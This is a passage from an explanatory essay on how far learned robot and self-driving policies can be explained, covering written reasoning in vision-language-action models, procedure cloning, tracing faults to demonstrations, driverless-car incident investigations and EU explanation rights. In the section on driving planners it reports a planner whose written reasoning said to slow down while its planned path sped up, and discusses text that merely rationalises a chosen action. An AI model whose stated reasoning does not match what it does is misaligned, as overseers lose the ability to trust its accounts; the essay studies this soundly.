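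But the robot may not need to write the text to benefit from it. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), Chen, Belkhale and colleagues trained policies with the text but left it out of some examples, so the policies could also act without it. On a standard set of 90 simulated tasks, these policies succeeded about 90 per cent of the time without writing anything, about as often as policies that wrote everything out. Giving a policy meaningless extra words to process did not help, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Chen and colleagues think learning to produce the text teaches the network to represent useful things, such as where objects are.

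On a physical robot, writing out the full text still worked best, though it made the robot about three times slower. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), a newer system that reasons in both words and images, can also selectively skip its reasoning to save time. If a policy moves nearly as well without writing the text, its success is not evidence that the text determines its movements.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests this more directly. The researchers interrupted a policy after it had written only some of its steps, made it choose a movement, and compared that movement with the one it chose after writing them all. A large difference means that the movement depends on the missing text. The difference was notably small when the policy wrote no steps, which suggests that it could often choose much the same movement without them. The researchers think this is because the policy started out as OpenVLA, which had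 learned to act without writing.

A robot can also write a correct plan and fail to follow it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found that their policy's written plans were 100 per cent correct on familiar tasks and that most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. To reduce these failures, they had the policy propose ten sequences of movements, simulated the result of each, and used a separate model to find one that fulfilled the plan. This improved performance by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar tasks. Because the robot rejects movements that do not fit the plan, the plan partly explains why it made one sequence of movements instead of the other nine, but not how the policy came up with any of them.

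Self-driving cars have the same problem. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the driving model Alpamayo on 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning often made the model's planned path more accurate even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

They then trained their own planners, which described the scene, justified a manoeuvre, named it and produced a path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, they used Gemini to judge whether these parts agreed with one another and with the camera image. A planner trained only to reduce errors in its path was fully consistent 43.4 per cent of the time. Rewarding consistency as well raised this to 61.4 per cent but made the paths slightly less accurate.

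The researchers used AI to insert an unexpected hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes to test how the planners responded. In one scene, the planner trained only on path errors wrote that it should slow down but planned a path that sped up. The planner trained for consistency gave an appropriate explanation and a matching path in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which is only weak evidence that the training helped, and all the planners did badly. None of them had seen AI-generated images in training, which may have made the test harder than a real hazard would be.

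Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that text consistent with a planner's path can still be a rationalisation. The planner might choose its path directly from the image and separately write a description that fits. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the text and check whether the path changes too. If the text determines the path, changing "keep to the lane" to "turn right" should make the car turn right, whatever the image shows.

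### What the words leave out

Even if a robot's text did determine its movements, it would describe them only in outline. For a shoelace, Zawalski and colleagues' format might produce the entries marked "yes":

| Part of the skill | Example | In the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Make two loops, cross them, pull them tight | Yes |
| Current subtask | The loops have not crossed yet, so cross them | Yes |
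| Objects | Where the shoe and the laces are in the image | Yes |
| Direction | Move left | Yes |
| Grip | How firmly to pinch the loop | No |
| Force | How hard to pull | No |
| Timing | When to relax one pinch so that the other loop can pass | No |

People who describe a skill tend to stop at about the same level, and so did the written instructions for tying a bow.

The movement phrases are coarse. Zawalski and colleagues used 729 of them, while each OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, different actions. On average, each phrase therefore covers about 100 trillion actions. A robot would use only a tiny fraction of these, and the positions of the gripper and objects narrow them down further. But a robot with a perfect plan can still drop the soup by choosing badly among the rest, and the text doesn't describe that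 choice.

Adding more words would not be an easy fix. The recordings would need to include force before anyone could label it, and the robot would need time to write. Chen and colleagues report that robots that write out their full reasoning choose an action only about once a second, while the shoelace robot sends its arms new positions fifty times a second. A lace could slip out of a gripper before a robot finished describing the slip.

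### Copying an expert's intermediate steps

The robots' text is a reconstruction, because nobody recorded what the demonstrators were thinking. When the expert is a computer program, its intermediate steps can be recorded. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained policies on such steps as well as on the programs' actions.

One expert found its way through mazes by searching. It spread out from the starting square, one ring of squares at a time, until it reached the goal, and then traced the route back to find the best first move. Ordinary behavioural cloning would keep only the maze, s, and the move, a. Procedure cloning also keeps a snapshot of the search after each ring, x₁ to x_L, and training makes this sum as large as possible:

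log p(a | x_L) + Σ_ℓ log p(x_ℓ | x_ℓ₋₁),  ℓ = 1, …, L

Here x₀ is the maze. The policy learns to predict each snapshot from the one before it, and to predict the move from the last snapshot. Given a new maze, it produces its own series of snapshots and then moves.

On mazes it had not seen, procedure cloning succeeded every time. Behavioural cloning failed every time on the larger mazes, although it had solved nearly all of its training mazes. The researchers also tried a policy that learned to predict the search steps as a side task but chose its move separately. It did better than plain behavioural cloning in small mazes but not in large ones, so using the steps to choose the move seems to matter.

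This design also removes the main doubt about the driving planners. The move depends only on x_L, so the policy cannot choose it directly from the maze and produce snapshots that have no effect on the choice. An engineer can also compare each snapshot with a real search and find the first one that is wrong. She still could not read how the network gets from one snapshot to the next, but she would know what each step was supposed to do. Yang and colleagues also describe a more flexible version in which the action can depend on the original situation as well, so the same doubt applies to that version.

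The method also helped when the expert was a program that used two simulated robot arms to sweep particles into bowls. The policy first predicted where the arms should go next, either the centre of the pile or a bowl, and then how to move. With 1,000 demonstrations it scored 83.9 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best earlier method. The intermediate step was only a target position, because that was what the program calculated.

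A programmer can have a search algorithm or a scripted robot save any value it computes. Someone still has to decide which values to keep, which Yang and colleagues expect to take some trial and error. They also suggest that a human demonstrator could explain the thinking behind each decision. This might work for a route or a chess move, which people partly work out in words. A demonstrator tying a bow could say "now I'm making the second loop", but robots can already get text like that from Gemini. A recording of where he looked would add a little more. Nothing records how he judged that the half-knot was tight enough, and as the surgeons' interviews suggest, he might leave this out even if asked.

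## What explanation can be asked of a system whose skill nobody can state?

People rarely need the whole of a skill in words. A passenger who asks why the driver braked wants to hear about the dog in the road, not the pressure on the pedal. How much of a trained policy its builders need to explain also depends on why someone is asking. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, people might ask about it for at least five purposes:

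| Purpose | Example question | What is usually enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | In what situations does the car brake late? | Replays with one thing changed, and the training examples behind the late braking |
| Contesting a decision | The company rejected my claim. Would the car have stopped if I had stepped out a second earlier? | A counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different |
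| Certifying safety | How often does the car brake late, and where has anyone checked? | A map of the tested conditions, with failure rates |
| Assigning responsibility | Who could have prevented this? | A log of events, and an account of how the company trained and tested the car |
| Teaching people | How can a learner brake this well? | Good examples and advice that a learner can use |

None of these answers contains a full procedure. A full procedure would help most with certification, because engineers can check a readable program for faults in situations nobody has tested, as Bastani and colleagues did with their Pong tree. A map of tested conditions always has gaps. Ten conditions, such as rain, glare and traffic, with five levels each make nearly ten million combinations, so testers can only test a sample and assume the policy behaves similarly between the tested combinations.

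Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals in 2017 as a much less demanding way to explain automated decisions, since they don't require examining the model's internals. A bank could tell a customer how much more she would have had to earn to get a loan. For the car, an engineer could replay the recorded scene with the pedestrian appearing a second earlier and see whether the policy brakes. But many counterfactuals can be true at once. Perhaps the car would also have stopped if the pedestrian had worn a lighter coat. A company could choose to mention only the counterfactual that suits it.

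### A school bus in Austin

An incident in Texas shows how much investigators can explain without knowing a car's full procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

1. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
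2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. The car sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
5. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone.

This helps considerably in assigning responsibility. A human assistant gave a wrong answer, and Waymo had designed the system so that the car could drive on after one wrong answer. But the report does not explain why the car needed human input or why the assistant gave that answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its report does not specify which parts of the software were hand-written and which were learned by a network. An engineer could still replay the scene with the answer "Yes" to find out whether the car would have waited.

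Finding and fixing the fault seems to have been harder. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo told the school district on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place, but a district letter quoted in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported five more violations after that. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The January incident may have had a different cause, since it involved a human mistake, but the five violations suggest that the November updates did not fully fix the problem.

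### Written rules and learned driving

Some faults are much easier to explain when people wrote the code by hand. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 report traces what the software did almost step by step. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When it identified an emergency, a rule delayed braking for a second in case it was a false alarm.

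An engineer could find each of these rules in the code and change it. The report gives a much fuller account of what the software did with each classification than of why the classifications were wrong. Driving software usually relies on trained networks to recognise objects, even when people have written the rules for what to do next.

Tesla has gone further and replaced the rules too. Its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, say that a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. If the car brakes late, engineers can't look for a line of code that causes the delay.

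Investigators can still describe what such a system does wrong. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency has linked nine incidents to the problem, including a fatal crash, and is looking at six more. In several, the system "lost track of or never detected" the vehicle ahead. Tesla judged that a software update might have affected three of the nine if the cars had already had it. Investigators with the recordings and both versions of the software could test this counterfactual without knowing how the network drives. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

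Responsibility for a crash may depend very little on the policy, and the NTSB reached its findings in two cases without needing a complete account of how the software drove. After a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A record of the pedal was enough for that finding. In the Uber case, the NTSB decided that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

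Secrecy can also prevent an explanation. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. Better tools for understanding networks would not help the public here, because the company may already know more than it has published.

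### Tracing a mistake to the demonstrations

An engineer who finds a fault in a learned policy can look for its source in the demonstrations. The obvious method is to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy and see what changes. Doing this for all 5,133 of the shoelace robot's demonstrations, at 265 hours of training each, would take about 155 years on the same chips.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the answer without retraining. They use an influence function, which measures how a result would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training:

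Ψ(ξ) = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

Here ξ is the demonstration and ℓ(ξ) is the policy's error in copying it. J is the policy's average result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as −1. ∇ means the rate of change as the network's weights change, and H describes how the total copying error curves around the trained weights. The term −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ) estimates how the weights would shift if the demonstration counted more, and multiplying it by ∇J estimates how that shift would change J.

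Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, because it depends on how the physical world responds to the robot. Agia and colleagues therefore estimate the influence from trial runs:

1. Run the policy several times and record whether each run succeeds.
2. For each action in each run, estimate how much the demonstration made the policy more likely to choose it.
3. Add up these effects, counting them as positive in successful runs and negative in failed ones, and take the average.

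Suppose a policy succeeds in 11 of 25 runs, and one demonstration has a total effect of 1 on the actions in each success and 3 on those in each failure. Without the adjustment for run length, its score is (11 × 1 − 14 × 3) / 25 = −1.24. The demonstration encourages the actions that lead to failure, so removing it should help.

They tested the method on a robot that had to take a book off a shelf. It was supposed to pull the book out horizontally, or vertically if another book was lying on top. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal ones had a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and the book on top fell. The robot succeeded 44 per cent of the time. The method identified horizontal pulls in front of a white background as harmful, and a policy trained on the remaining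 demonstrations succeeded 84 per cent of the time.

This method is a good way to find and reduce causal confusion, but it only ranks demonstrations. Someone still has to look at the worst ones and notice what they have in common, which was easy here because the researchers had set up the misleading background themselves. The estimates also take about as much compute as training the policy, and they don't account for how demonstrations affect one another. *ATHENA* (2026) extends the approach to a vision-language-action model, where compute matters even more.

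The most useful demonstrations for training a policy may not be the best ones for teaching people. In simulated tasks, policies trained on demonstrations selected by Agia and colleagues performed at least as well as those trained on demonstrations that people had rated more highly. A list of the recordings that most influenced a self-driving car would mean little to most pedestrians it injured, but it could help a pedestrian show that the company had trained the car on dangerous driving.

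### Readable models or tested performance?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build models that people can understand from the start, so that nobody has to settle for partial explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which ones.

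Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used and whose workings are secret.

This example has a few meaningful variables, whereas a driving network receives millions of pixels. The readable racing program was also slower than the network it copied. Rudin's proposals allow for this difficulty. She suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions, but only where an equally good interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who sells a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Even this would be useful for driving, because companies would have to try the readable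 alternative and publish the result.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London thinks careful evidence of a system's accuracy and reliability matters more than an account of how it works. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that plausible explanations in medicine have often been wrong. John Zerilli and three colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demanding much more explanation from machines than from people would be a double standard, because people can't fully explain their own decisions either.

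This argument applies well to skills. Nobody could get a driving licence if candidates had to write down how they steer, so examiners watch them drive instead. Hospitals let surgeons operate even if the surgeons leave out many of the steps when they teach.

A short driving test is enough for people partly because examiners already know a lot about them. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a coat will almost certainly stop for one in a costume, because people have similar eyes and years of experience with other people. A learned policy that passes the same test might have learned to respond to the coat, so it needs a much longer test that includes situations examiners wouldn't bother to try on a person.

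Copies of a policy can also fail together. If one driver in 100 would misread a certain arrangement of bus lights, about 30 of 3,000 drivers would make the mistake. If a policy has a one in 100 chance of the same weakness and a company installs it in 3,000 cars, the expected number of cars with the weakness is still 30, but either all 3,000 have it or none do. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin that morning, but their drivers' mistakes don't directly affect how anyone else drives.

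Liability also differs between a human driver and a learned policy. A driver can lose his licence or go to prison, which gives him a reason to be careful, and a court can ask him what he saw. Punishment can't make a policy more careful, so any incentive has to act on the company that built it. Unlike a driver, though, the company can replay the same scene a thousand times, and an update that works fixes the fault in every car.

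An update also makes earlier test results less reliable. American drivers cover very roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower than theirs. If a major update changes how the cars drive, some of that evidence may no longer apply.

London and Zerilli are therefore right that a policy's builders should not have to state its whole procedure before anyone can use it. But the comparison with people does not justify giving the policy a human driving test. It is reasonable to require much broader testing, new tests after major updates, and recordings that investigators can replay.

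### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone can use this right if:

- an organisation made a decision about them using the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act;
- the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way;
- they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

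Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It does not have to give a procedure for the system's skill. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

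Article 86, like most of the Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the classification rules. For systems in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. Systems already on the market by that date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

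A learned motor skill will almost never fall under Article 86. Tying shoelaces is not in Annex III. Safety components for managing road traffic are, but Article 86 excludes them. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval laws, and Article 86 is not among the few articles of the AI Act that apply to products in that group. The July amendment moved machinery, which will include many industrial robots, into the same group. A movement such as braking is also not usually a decision that an organisation makes about a person.

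The right to an explanation under Article 86 could apply to an AI system that judges someone else's motor skill. Once the rules apply, a driver could ask for an explanation if a bus company dismissed him because an AI system had rated his braking as dangerous. A passenger injured when a driverless bus braked badly could not use Article 86 to ask why the bus braked that way.

Data protection law already gives people a similar right when a fully automated decision uses their personal data and significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. The court added that a counterfactual, which tells the person how different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient. According to an argument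 published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this older right may leave Article 86 with limited practical effect. Neither right is likely to help someone hit by a car, because an emergency manoeuvre is rarely a decision based on personal data.

Product liability law will probably be more useful to that person. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new rules that treat software as a product. The rules will let courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective, a court can presume the defect once the injured person shows that it was likely. The manufacturer would then have to rebut the presumption, even if its own engineers could not explain why the car failed to brake.
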